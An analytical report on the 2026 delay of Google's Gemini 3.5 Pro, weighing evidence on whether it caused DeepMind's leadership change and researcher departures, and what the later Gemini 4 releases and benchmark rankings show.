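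Alphabet shares fell by as much as 5.4% on 5 August, after the Wall Street Journal reported that Dean was leaving with three colleagues (*Alphabet shares fall 5% as AI pioneer Jeff Dean exits*, 2026). Fortune (2026) linked a fall of around 5% to the change of leadership. Both pieces of news came out the same day, so it is unclear from the share price which mattered more. A similar fall in June, when two prominent researchers left but the management stayed, suggests that departures alone could have caused the August fall. IBTimes UK described investors in June as increasingly concerned about Google's AI strategy.

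The largest fall came in October, when Google already had a new flagship model on sale, so Alphabet's shares could evidently fall sharply without a model delay. *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributed the fall to advertising revenue that missed estimates and to capital spending of $51.4 billion, which exceeded the $42.3 billion in cash that Alphabet's operations generated. Growth in search advertising had slowed to 12%, from 19% in the first quarter (Pichai, *Q1 2026 earnings call*, 2026) and 17% in the second.

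These falls followed a long rise, when investors thought Alphabet was ahead of its rivals. On 21 July, its shares were down about 9% from late April but still up nearly 13% for the year, the second-best performance among the seven companies.

### The customers a coding gap costs

Most people who use the Gemini app would not notice if it were worse than Claude at repairing a large program, but professional programmers would, and they can bring a model's maker far more revenue per person. An attempt by Claude Opus 5 on the DeepSWE benchmark costs $11.84 on average. At that rate, a programmer who gave an agent ten such jobs each working day would spend about $2,400 a month, while someone who uses a free chatbot pays nothing.

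Anthropic's revenue is a sign of how large this market had become. Its annualised revenue, which projects a recent rate of sales over a whole year, rose from $14 billion in February to $47 billion in May and $65 billion by the end of July, according to Airefs. Claude has a fraction of ChatGPT's consumer traffic, and Airefs attributes the gap between its traffic and Anthropic's revenue to businesses that use the models through the API. Not all of that work is coding, and Gemini 3.5 Pro would not have won all of it even if Google had released it on time. But Anthropic added $18 billion of annualised revenue between May and the end of July, when Google had hoped to be selling a stronger coding model.

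Dave Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, told Sophia and Singh that Google was "missing the boat on AI coding" but that its strategy was "all about the ecosystem". Google risked losing software companies, startups and the engineering departments of large firms as customers. A bank that uses Gemini to answer customers' calls could stay with Google Cloud while its programmers bought Claude.

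Without a competitive Pro model, Google also had to rely more on its cheaper models, where prices were falling quickly. On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its low-cost model, by 80%. Two weeks later Google halved the price of Flash.

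## Whether the delays caused the change of leadership

The delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro probably did not cause the handover from Hassabis to Kavukcuoglu, though it may have hastened it. By August 2026, Hassabis had been giving up control of Gemini for at least a year, including the weeks in late 2025 when Google's model led the rankings. There is even less evidence that the delay made Dean and his three colleagues leave.

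Much of the commentary in August 2026 combined three claims that need different evidence: that the change of leadership came after the delay, that the delay hastened it, and that the delay caused it. The dates show that the first is true. The second means that Google would have made the change anyway, but later, if the model had come out in June. The third means that a June release would have kept Hassabis in his job. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the model had been released on time, so the most useful test is how much of the change Google had already made before the model was late.

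### What employees told Fortune

In her first story for Fortune, on 5 August, Nolan wrote that the restructuring came at a difficult time for Google, and mentioned the late model and the loss of Shazeer and Jumper. She claimed only that these events came at around the same time, not that they caused the restructuring, though a reader could easily infer that they did.

Five days later Nolan published an investigation that draws on three current DeepMind employees and a former one, all unnamed. She counted three missed deadlines for 3.5 Pro. Google had announced only one of them, the June deadline. Three engineers blamed the delays on the company's failure to make coding a priority, and one of them traced the mistake to the summer of 2025. This engineer said that by the time Google noticed, months had passed and the problem had become political.

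Another engineer described a "big internal debacle" that "might have also contributed to speeding up some of these power shifts". The engineer said that when something at Google underperforms badly, the company usually responds with a large reorganisation that moves computing power and priorities around.

This is the most direct evidence that the delay mattered, but it is a guess. The engineer said only that the delay "might" have hastened shifts already under way, and told Nolan that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for a while. There is no sign that the engineer knew how Pichai had reached his decision. According to Cai, most of the laboratory's staff learned of the change as it became public. Nolan also suggested, without citing a source, that executives in Mountain View had perhaps run out of patience.

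Her sources also complained that Hassabis was absent. One engineer had never seen him walk around the Gemini team's part of the office, and contrasted him with Brin, who was "incredibly hands-on". Google's spokesperson replied that Hassabis was frequently in the London office, visited Mountain View regularly and covered both time zones. The complaint is about his distance from Gemini over a long period, so it would have applied even if the model had been on time.

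### How long Hassabis had been stepping back

On the day of the announcement, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, an article for the news site Semafor, that the handover had been at least a year in the making. Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking told Albergotti that Hassabis had not been forced out. They said he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive and preferred the role of a visionary scientist. Albergotti had interviewed Hassabis in June and found him uninterested in talking about Google's AI products.

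People who know an executive's private thinking are often his friends or advisers, who would have reason to call his exit voluntary even if it wasn't. Their account of the timing is easier to check. Two of Cai's sources put the start even earlier, saying Hassabis passed management of Gemini to his deputies shortly after getting work on the model under way in 2023. The Information wrote that the August news "doesn't mean much", because Kavukcuoglu was already running the laboratory day to day. A source told Axios that Kavukcuoglu had been more formally involved than Hassabis in recent model releases.

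Google says the leadership changed because Hassabis wanted to concentrate on AGI and science. In memos to staff, Hassabis wrote that he had decided it was the right time to hand over his operational duties because AGI was close, and Pichai wrote that the two had been "long discussing" a role focused on AGI and science. Pichai also presented the move as a promotion, posting on X that Hassabis was "stepping up", as Search Engine Roundtable noted.

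Hassabis may have wanted a different job because AGI seemed near, but that hardly explains why he took it in August. According to SmarterX, he had told Axios that AGI could arrive as soon as 2030, which was still more than three years away. The timing may simply reflect when he and Pichai finished a long conversation that summer.

Neither memo mentions Gemini 3.5 Pro. Pichai cited demand for Flash, the new cyber model and downloads of Gemma, Google's family of open models, and Hassabis looked ahead to Gemini 4. The omission is weak evidence either way, since a chief executive would be unlikely to tell staff that their leader had lost his job because a product failed. Pichai did write that Google had to work faster and was focused on the areas where it needed to improve. In a third memo, quoted by Axios, Kavukcuoglu wrote that his main concern was a clear path to delivering the Gemini roadmap,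 and that the company had to work with "absolute intention and velocity". Delivery was evidently part of the new job, though any new head of Gemini would have said something similar.

### Brin, the cloud business and the move to California

Brin has no executive title at Google, but he had been closely involved with Gemini well before the delay. Hassabis described Brin as being "in the weeds" in a February podcast interview with Fortune (2026).

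In April, while Anthropic was previewing its powerful Claude Mythos model, Brin urged hundreds of Google DeepMind employees at a town hall to move faster. One of Cai's sources described the meeting, and two said that Brin had been pressing key staff in recent months to commit fully to Gemini. He made much the same point in his memo on coding. All this happened before Google announced 3.5 Pro, so Brin first became alarmed because rivals had pulled ahead.

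One source also told Cai that Kavukcuoglu had Brin's backing. That does not mean Brin chose Kavukcuoglu or asked Pichai to move Hassabis aside. Google declined to answer questions about Brin's recent involvement.

The Financial Times described a larger role for Brin. OODA Loop's *Google's AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind's Hassabis steps aside* reproduces the opening of the newspaper's report, which cites a dozen people familiar with the company, including current and former staff. They described a fundamental reordering that moved control of Google's AI work from London back to Silicon Valley and cemented Brin's influence. Kavukcuoglu now leads Gemini and works at a desk beside Brin's.

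A second-hand summary, King of Computer Media's *Google AI leadership shake-up* (2026), adds that the transition had been planned for months and that executives were frustrated with Hassabis's dismissive attitude to commercial uses of AI, including his decision to give away AlphaFold, the protein-structure prediction system that won him a share of the Nobel Prize. The summary also says that Brin oversees Gemini directly, but this overstates his role because Pichai put Kavukcuoglu in charge. A desk next to the co-founder is evidence of influence but not of authority.

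Google Cloud's leaders had their own reasons to welcome the change. A source told Cai that they thought Kavukcuoglu's takeover would help commercialisation. He had dealt with them more directly than Hassabis had, and they expected him to ease the tension with DeepMind over who got Google's scarce AI chips. Cai also mentioned a 2025 Reuters report in which insiders said Hassabis had worked against projects that might have earned Alphabet money. Hassabis's allies denied that he neglected the business.

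Google had meanwhile been moving DeepMind's scientists onto work closer to its commercial priorities. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* covers a Financial Times report of 29 July that most of the original AlphaFold authors had changed jobs within the company over the previous year. Some went to Gemini projects and others to subjects such as genomics and nuclear fusion. Kavukcuoglu was already in California, but a spokesperson told Nolan that power was not shifting to Mountain View and that much of the laboratory's leadership would stay in London.

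Insiders told The Verge that Hassabis had lost influence to a faster, product-focused push on Gemini, according to ZURB's *Jeff Dean and three top Google researchers quit DeepMind*. This is compatible with Semafor's account of a voluntary exit, because a scientist who loses control of his laboratory's main project may well stop enjoying the job and be glad to give it up. People close to Hassabis told the Financial Times that he felt relieved, partly because he could keep some influence without moving to the United States.

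### Why Dean and his colleagues left

Dean attributed his departure to an idea that he and three friends had become excited about. "The four of us have been chatting about this a little bit," he told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview quoted by PYMNTS's *Google's Longtime AI Strategist Leaving to Launch Own Company*. He told the New York Times that outside a public company they could make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. Pichai said Dean wanted to try something new after 27 years.

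The reasons Dean gave fit what else is known about the laboratory, though he had good reason to be polite about a company that was backing his startup. Three of Cai's sources said that staff under some of the departing leaders had been unusually free to do research unrelated to training Gemini. By August, top management was telling staff to catch up with rivals. Discovery Loop's plan to automate scientific experiments would have been harder to pursue inside a company with that priority.

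Google's April agreement with the Pentagon may have been another reason. It lets the US military use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. The Verge's *Does Google even want to win at AI?* reports that Dean signed a public letter against lethal autonomous weapons in 2018 and, before leaving Google, a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the US government over military uses of AI. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who had already resigned over the agreement, updated his essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) on 5 August to say that Dean had left "honoring his pledge".

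That is Turner's interpretation. The reasons Dean gave the two newspapers, in the passages that PYMNTS and Axios quote, concern research and not weapons. He also kept Google as an investor and supplier, which would be unusual for someone resigning in protest, although he could have disliked the agreement and still wanted the money.

Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that the changes were "not the actions of people excited about Gemini 4 Pro". This inference from behaviour is shaky, because researchers as well known as these four can raise money for a company of their own whenever they like. Hayden Field, The Verge's senior AI reporter, quoted the line approvingly in the site's interview but had no separate evidence for it.

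Kan and colleagues' explanation of DeepMind's problems is more useful than their interpretation of the resignations. They blamed a slow, timid culture and a lack of conviction about AI, and said Dean and Shazeer were not the problem. They also pointed to chip sales, estimating that Google will sell directly to Anthropic more than a fifth of the TPUs it ships between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027. On this account, the late model and the resignations both resulted from how Google runs its AI business, and neither necessarily caused the other.

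The Information reported internal chatter that Dean had become less central to Gemini, though employees still revered him. If the chatter was right, Dean was less likely to have left because one Gemini model was late. The chatter did not concern Vinyals, who was also a technical lead and whose reasons are not public.

### The departures before August

Researchers had been leaving DeepMind for years, but the losses became much more prominent in June. The table gives the main departures before Dean's.

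| Date | Who left | Known for | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou | Antonoglou worked on AlphaGo, the Go-playing program | Founded Reflection AI |
| Late 2025 or early 2026 | David Silver | AlphaGo and its successors | Founded Ineffable Intelligence |
| June 2026 | Noam Shazeer | Co-leading Gemini | OpenAI |
| June 2026 | John Jumper | AlphaFold | Anthropic |
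| Soon after Jumper | Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel | AlphaFold | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Alex Turner | AI safety research | Resigned over the Pentagon agreement |

Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the news about Shazeer and the news about Jumper came within a day of each other. Employees gave her several reasons for the wider exodus: large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, shares in OpenAI and Anthropic that might rise sharply in value when the companies went public, sinking morale, and frustration at being behind. Only the frustration, which Nolan (2026), in *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, linked to coding benchmarks, had much to do with Gemini's performance.

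Some staff were also exhausted. One engineer told Nolan they had worked 60-hour weeks for a long time because they had so much catching up to do. Google had offered some people large retention bonuses, but those would do little to relieve exhaustion.

DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures began falling before the delay, according to Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind was hiring about 12 researchers and engineers for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring two. Anthropic's ratio in 2025 was 22 and OpenAI's was 5.7. A quarter of the people who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic.

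Zeki's numbers do not support its further claim that DeepMind had suffered a net loss in language models, the field that matters most for Gemini. Of the people who left, 19.2% specialised in language and multimodal models, against 15.6% of those who joined. With two arrivals for each departure, 100 leavers would include about 19 such specialists and 200 joiners about 31. DeepMind would therefore have gained specialists overall, even as they became a smaller share of its staff. The specialists who left may still have been better than those who joined, which a headcount does not measure.

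The falling ratio is also consistent with Google's statement that fewer of its AI staff left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, because the ratio drops when hiring slows. Zeki works from public information and may miss people.

Some researchers had lost interest in the laboratory for reasons unrelated to its falling behind. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI, to keep useful findings from competitors. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, but that Google then asked them to build products.

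The resignations over the Pentagon agreement have the clearest cause. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed': Google DeepMind Scientists Revolt Over Secret Pentagon Deal* reports that Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, wrote on 28 April that he felt "incredibly ashamed" of the agreement. More than 580 Google employees later signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider, and in May a group of London staff began a campaign for union recognition. Turner resigned in June after months of arguing against the agreement internally and trying to enlist Dean as an ally. In his essay, he wrote that senior management had insisted Google would not sign. He and the others who resigned over the agreement would have had the same grievance even if Gemini 3.5 Pro had arrived on time and outperformed every rival.

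### Whether the exits slowed the model or the delay drove people out

The departures in June came too late to explain why Gemini was weak at coding. Google had formed its coding strike team by April, and Pichai conceded the weakness in May. Shazeer's exit could have made the weakness harder to fix, since the change of training data that produced disappointing results came later that month, but none of the reporting connects the two. Dean and Vinyals left five weeks after the deadline.

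The case that departures slowed the model is stronger for less famous people. Kan and colleagues wrote in July that most of Gemini's best specialists in reinforcement learning, the training that rewards a model for successful attempts, had recently left. Losing them would hurt the same part of the work that held up 3.5 Pro. But they give no numbers or dates, and the only people they name in the sentence making this claim are Shazeer and Jumper.

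The dates also count against the opposite idea, that the delay drove people out. Shazeer and Jumper announced their moves before the end of June, while Google could still have released the model on time. They may have known that it would be late or disappointing. But Google's position in coding had already been poor for months, and an ambitious researcher could have noticed that before any deadline was missed.

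A shortage of chips could have caused both problems. On 18 May, the day before Google promised the model for June, Bloomberg's *Google's Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026) reported that the company's AI researchers had to wait for computing power. After the August departures, CNBC reported that many researchers were frustrated by limited access to TPUs while Google Cloud was selling the same chips to Anthropic. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages*, which summarises CNBC's report, adds that Google allocates computing power years ahead but can change its priorities with little notice.

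Two of Cai's sources said limited capacity had also left coding short of resources, so the same shortage plausibly weakened the model and gave researchers a reason to go to a competitor. This explanation has better support than either direct link, because several outlets reported parts of it, one of them before the delay began. It does not explain every departure, since more chips would not have kept Turner and might not have kept an engineer who expected to become rich at Anthropic.

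### Testing the claim against the handover

The table shows what each account of the handover to Kavukcuoglu supports. The Financial Times report is cited through the two pages that relay it.

| Account | Basis | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Nolan, 5 August | Google's statements and recent events | The handover came after the delay |
| Nolan, 10 August | Four current and former employees | The delay might have hastened it |
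| Cai, 12 August | Seven people with knowledge of Gemini | Google was trying to catch up with rivals, and power had been shifting since 2025 |
| Financial Times, in OODA Loop and King of Computer Media | A dozen people familiar with Google | A commercial push, planned for months |
| Albergotti, 5 August | Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking | Hassabis wanted to go, over at least a year |
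| Pichai and Hassabis, 5 August | Their own memos | A long-discussed move towards AGI and science |

No account in the table says that Hassabis would have stayed if Google had released the model in June. Several date the change to a time when there was no delay. Four of Cai's sources said other DeepMind leaders lost influence in the months after Kavukcuoglu's promotion in 2025. Gemini 3 Pro took first place that November. If poor results had been causing the transfer of power, this success should have slowed or reversed it, but there is no sign that it did.

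Google also promoted Kavukcuoglu, who had been overseeing the delayed 3.5 Pro. He was a more obvious person to blame for the delay than Hassabis, whom several sources describe as barely involved. If Google had changed its leadership to punish the delay, it would probably have started with Kavukcuoglu.

Pichai could still have wanted to fix the delay without wanting to punish anyone. If having too many leaders had hurt Gemini, giving one of them the final say was a sensible remedy, whoever had supervised the work before. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, quoted in The Week's *Google*, made roughly this argument, writing that Google had "too many cooks in the kitchen" and that making Kavukcuoglu's position official would remove some infighting and bureaucracy. An executive similarly told Albergotti that people at Google expected the change to speed up AI development. On this view, the delay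 could have led Pichai to complete in August a transfer that might otherwise have taken longer.

The model's weakness in coding explains the urgency better than the missed date does, though it is reasonable to argue that the delay hastened the change. If Google had released 3.5 Pro as it stood on 30 June, customers would have found that it trailed Claude and GPT at writing software, and Brin and the cloud executives would have had nearly the same complaints. Only a much better model would have relieved the pressure, and even then Hassabis would have preferred science to management.

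The choice of 5 August remains unexplained. Alphabet gave Cai no details of what prompted the moves or why they coincided. If the handover had been planned for months, Google could have waited until it had a new flagship model and avoided a week of headlines about a laboratory in trouble, so something may have forced the date. The delay could have been the reason, but so could Dean's startup, because Google could not have kept the loss of its chief scientist quiet for long and may have preferred to announce all the bad news at once.

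### Testing it against the founders' exit

Google said the handover and Dean's departure were unconnected. That is hard to accept completely, because they were announced on the same date and somebody must have coordinated the announcements. But companies often announce separate decisions together, and Hassabis gave up a management job while staying with the company, whereas Dean left. According to Albergotti, Dean had few people reporting to him and did not run a major division, so his exit meant a loss of expertise and prestige more than a change in who was in charge.

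The four founders of Discovery Loop probably did not leave in reaction to the handover. On the day of the announcement, Discovery Loop already had a name, a website, and Google's agreement to invest and supply computing power. Those arrangements would have taken more than a day, so the founders must have decided to leave before 5 August. They may have known by then what Pichai was planning for Hassabis, and Dean and Vinyals certainly knew the state of Gemini 3.5 Pro.

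The case that the delay caused this exit depends almost entirely on SemiAnalysis's inference that Dean and Vinyals had lost faith in Gemini. Dean's own explanation, the attraction of a well-funded startup and the narrowing freedom to do other research count against it. Dean's discomfort with military work may also have contributed. The delay could have affected the timing. Two technical leads who wanted to leave might have stayed a few more months to see a promising flagship released, and they had little reason to wait for a model with no release date. But no one has reported that Dean or Vinyals reasoned this way.

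## What the Gemini 4 releases show about the delay

Google released four Gemini 4 models between 30 September and 18 November 2026, and one of them, Carbon, led the Intelligence Index for up to three weeks. Google could evidently still build a model as good as its rivals', so the trouble with Gemini 3.5 Pro was narrower than many observers had feared in August. The releases are weaker evidence about the leadership change, because Google began training Gemini 4 before Hassabis handed over to Kavukcuoglu.

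### Four models in seven weeks

Google first mentioned Gemini 4 on 21 July, when pre-training had begun. Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026) suggested that the mention may have been bigger news than the three Flash models in the same post, since Google had looked almost quiet next to Anthropic and OpenAI. That week, Pichai promised investors new models almost every month, a promise that Lundy's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* called an "operational pivot".

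Google kept that promise. It released Flash models in August and early September, followed by the Gemini 4 models in the table.

| Model | Open to selected users (2026) | Wider release (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 13 October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | 10 November |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | – | 12 November |
| Gemini 4 Neon | – | 18 November |

Argon reached general availability 84 days after Google said that pre-training had begun, but 236 days after the release of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the previous top model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had come out only 93 days after Gemini 3 Pro.

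Argon and Carbon each went to selected users 13 days before everyone else. Kovacs (2026) wrote in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that Argon's first users were cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program. They got the model without the guardrails that normally stop it from helping with hacking. Zorz (2026) reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that developers, businesses and consumers had to wait. Giving defenders access first makes sense, because a model that finds flaws for them can find the same flaws for attackers. Google said Argon had already found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide.

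Business Insider reported that some outside testers had Gemini 3.5 Pro by late June, and Google's website still listed it as "coming soon" in early September. If Google needs about two weeks to get a finished model from its first outside users to its customers, as those 13 days suggest, outside testing alone can't explain a wait of more than two months. Two launches are a small sample, but they fit the reports that the model itself was not good enough.

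### What the new models cost

Gemini 4 models are named after chemical elements instead of carrying the Pro and Flash labels, and the names don't indicate how capable each model is. Willison found the prices confusing too, and more so after Neon arrived. He asked three of the models to draw a pelican on a bicycle, his usual informal test, and published what each one cost. The table shows his results at high reasoning effort. The last column divides the cost by the number of tokens written, which gives a nearly exact price per output token because the prompt was only 40 tokens long.

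| Model | Tokens written | Cost | Time | Implied price per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 20,305 | 20.31 cents | 4 min 11 s | $10.00 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 9,691 | 14.55 cents | 1 min 11 s | $15.00 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 5,311 | 3.99 cents | 19 s | $7.50 |

Although Neon costs 50% more per token than Carbon, its drawing cost 28% less because it generated fewer than half as many tokens. One drawing is weak evidence, but Artificial Analysis (2026) also found, in a much larger set of tests, that Neon cost about 17% less per task than Carbon and was slightly more capable.

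These prices also bear on why Google held back 3.5 Pro. Google would have had to justify charging more for it than for a Flash model that was improving quickly. Carbon solved this problem because its implied price is below the $12 that Google charged for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it was far enough ahead of the Flash models for customers to see what they were paying for.

### The dispute over Argon's scores

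On the day Google announced Argon, Bloomberg reported that some employees who had used it doubted that its benchmark scores meant much. The fullest account comes from 鲍, in *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑*, an article for the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. People with direct knowledge of the model said it did well on standard benchmarks but less well in employees' own work, especially on some coding tasks. One of them named front-end design, which covers the parts of an app or website that users see. Pichai had praised Gemini's front ends in May, but he meant those produced in a single attempt, and employees would more often be changing the interface of an existing product.

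Two people familiar with Gemini 4 told Bloomberg that it seemed to suffer from *benchmaxxing*, which means tuning a model to do well on tests at the expense of being useful. This can happen without cheating if engineers choose between candidate models by their scores on a few public benchmarks. They will tend to keep the candidate that happens to suit those benchmarks, and its scores will overstate how well it does elsewhere. Edwin Chen, founder of the startup Surge AI, compared the practice to a parent boasting about a child's SAT score. Surge sells training data and evaluations made by people, so Chen has a commercial interest in doubts about standard tests, though the criticism is common.

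Google said it was inaccurate to claim that Gemini 4 did badly at coding or in other areas, a denial also covered in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026). This was firmer than its response in July, when it did not contest Bloomberg's report that 3.5 Pro was months behind. To support the denial, Google pointed to remarks Kavukcuoglu had made a week earlier at a conference held by The Information, where he said he was encouraged by the model's performance and had no doubt that Google was at the frontier. He spoke before the report on Gemini 4 came out, so he could not have been answering its specific complaints.

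Google's staff disagreed about whether Gemini had caught up with its rivals. 凤凰网's *谷歌发布旗舰AI模型Gemini 4 Argon 内部质疑编程实战表现* (2026) reports that some employees thought Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra were improving faster than Gemini, and that Gemini 4 would trail them in some areas even at its best. Others thought the new model had caught up. One employee who knew its development well said there was a broad consensus inside the company that it was at the frontier, and denied that it struggled with messy, real programming work. Alphabet's shares lost the day's gains after Bloomberg's report, then rose about 1.7% in after-hours trading once Google had announced the model.

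Google's published comparison is inconclusive. *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an audit by the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, examined the 19 rows of the table Google published on 13 October. Argon had the highest score on 13 rows, tied on one and trailed on five. Google ran Argon's test itself on ten rows, so Argon's score in at least three of its 13 wins came from another source. The audit found an outside check for only one of Google's headline claims, first place on a composite benchmark called the Vals Index. Argon led that index by 1.9 points over a model that Google had left out of its table.

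Argon did worse on the Intelligence Index than in Google's table. At the end of October, Artificial Analysis scored Carbon nine points above Argon and about one point above the best rival, which puts Argon roughly eight points behind that rival. Two weeks earlier, Google had described Argon as outperforming other frontier models. Rivals may have improved in those two weeks, and the index uses different tests from Google's table, but a gap that large supports the employees who thought Argon still trailed Fable and Astra. It does not confirm the more specific complaint that Argon was worse in daily use than on benchmarks, because the index also consists of benchmarks.

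### Carbon and Neon on the Intelligence Index

Carbon took first place on 28 October, when only selected users had access. By 18 November, Artificial Analysis ranked Neon third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's lead therefore lasted at most three weeks, compared with about nine weeks for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the spring. Most customers could not use Carbon until 10 November, so they had a first-place Gemini model for at most eight days, and possibly not at all.

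Third place in November was still much better than tenth place in September. Neon's coding result is also more relevant to the delay than its overall rank, because weak coding had reportedly kept 3.5 Pro off the market. As a coding agent, Neon scored about the same as Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at about half the cost per task. By this measure, Google had fixed the weakness within five months of the missed deadline. The employees' objection to Argon's scores could also apply to Neon's, but Artificial Analysis ran these tests itself, so they are less likely to have been chosen to flatter the model.

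Artificial Analysis moved the index to version 5 in October, so Google's summer and autumn scores are not comparable. A new version can change the ranking as well as the scale. In June, for example, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three of the index's tests, removed one and gave more weight to work by agents. It also replaced a telecoms customer-service test with a banking one, and recalibrated the ratings on its test of professional work. A lab whose models are good at long tasks would gain from such changes without releasing anything. Ranks on a single date are comparable because every model on the list has taken the same tests.

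### What Argon owed to Gemini 3.5 Pro

Argon's model card, the technical summary that Google publishes with a model, is further evidence that Argon was not Gemini 3.5 Pro under a new name. According to the card, Argon is not derived from a prior model, which means Google did not make it by adjusting an existing one, though engineers may have reused data or methods. Google DeepMind's list of these documents, *Model cards*, has none for 3.5 Pro. The latest card there for a Pro model is Gemini 3.1 Pro's, from February.

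Bloomberg's sources said Google had abandoned 3.5 Pro because it did not meet internal goals. SemiAnalysis had made the same claim in August without giving a source.

### How much credit the new leadership deserves

Google had started pre-training Gemini 4 at least 15 days before it changed the leadership of Google DeepMind. By then, engineers must have chosen the first model's size and training data. Dean and Vinyals were still technical leads, and Hassabis was still chief executive. Kavukcuoglu was already overseeing the models, so he deserves credit for Argon, but mostly for work he did before his promotion.

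The new arrangement could have helped with later work. Eight weeks passed between the handover and Argon's announcement, and Google probably did much of the post-training in that time. A single person with the final say might have settled arguments over computing power or release dates more quickly. Google's releases sped up in the autumn, but they had already sped up in the summer, when the gap between Flash releases was shrinking.

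A fairer test would be a model that Google began to pre-train after 5 August. Google had already begun pre-training Argon by then, and it has not said when it began pre-training the other three. Gemini 4 also did well in the months after Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer left, but they were there while Google planned it, so any harm from their departure would be more likely to appear in the next generation.

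The order of events matters in judging whether the delay led to the change of leadership. Google responded to the delay with a larger model, which was in training before anyone announced a new job for Hassabis. Pichai therefore did not need a different manager to start that work, although he may have wanted one to finish it.

### The August forecasts

Carbon took first place 82 days after Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis gave Google no chance of ever reaching the state of the art again. They could reply that leading one index for three weeks is not the same as reaching the state of the art. Google's lead was thin and brief, but even a lead like that contradicts a forecast of zero. Kan and colleagues also inferred that Dean and Vinyals had left because they were not excited about Gemini 4, and that inference holds up little better. The two men may have been unexcited, but if so, their mood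 was a poor predictor of how the models would turn out.

In early September, Shao reported that many people in the industry still questioned whether Google could catch up. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, mocked Google by posting "gemini who?" on X after Meta's new model had overtaken all of Google's in the rankings. Google rose from tenth place to first in eight weeks.

FutureSearch did better in early August by considering Google's past launches as well as its current rank. It overestimated the gap, putting Google's best models roughly 15 points behind when Artificial Analysis's own figures for 6 August show 11. But it also noted that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had both entered the index in first place, and concluded that Google had a strong record of overtaking its rivals with a new generation. Two launches are a small sample, and Argon did not enter in first place, though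 Carbon did four weeks later.

The pessimists had judged Google by what it was selling when its best product was a small model and its next large one was still in training. A lab looks strongest just after a big release, then progressively weaker until the next one. Optimists in late October could have overestimated Google, since Carbon was new and Anthropic and OpenAI were about to release models that would outperform it.

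### What the recovery leaves unexplained

It is still unclear what Google did differently. Bloomberg's sources described Gemini 4 as very large, which fits Pichai's case for a larger base model. But Google had also been changing its training data and methods, so size may not be the only difference.

Carbon makes the delay harder to explain. It scored nine points above Argon only four weeks after Argon's announcement, which is too little time to pre-train a new flagship from scratch. Google may have trained the two models in parallel, or it may have improved a shared base model in post-training. If post-training alone can add nine points, it is unclear why months of extra work did not do the same for 3.5 Pro.

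Google's standard for releasing a model may have changed too. In June it held back 3.5 Pro because of poor coding, according to several reports, yet in September it announced Argon while some employees were complaining about Argon's coding. The most likely reason is that Argon was a much better model. But Google also had less freedom to wait than in June, because it had gone seven months without a new flagship, its shares had fallen repeatedly, and it had told investors to judge it by Gemini 4.

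The cost of the abandoned model is also unknown. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that a single training run for a frontier model can cost up to $400 million, excluding researchers' pay. Even $400 million would have been less than 1% of Alphabet's capital spending in the second quarter. The computing time was probably a greater loss than the money, because Google was short of chips all summer.
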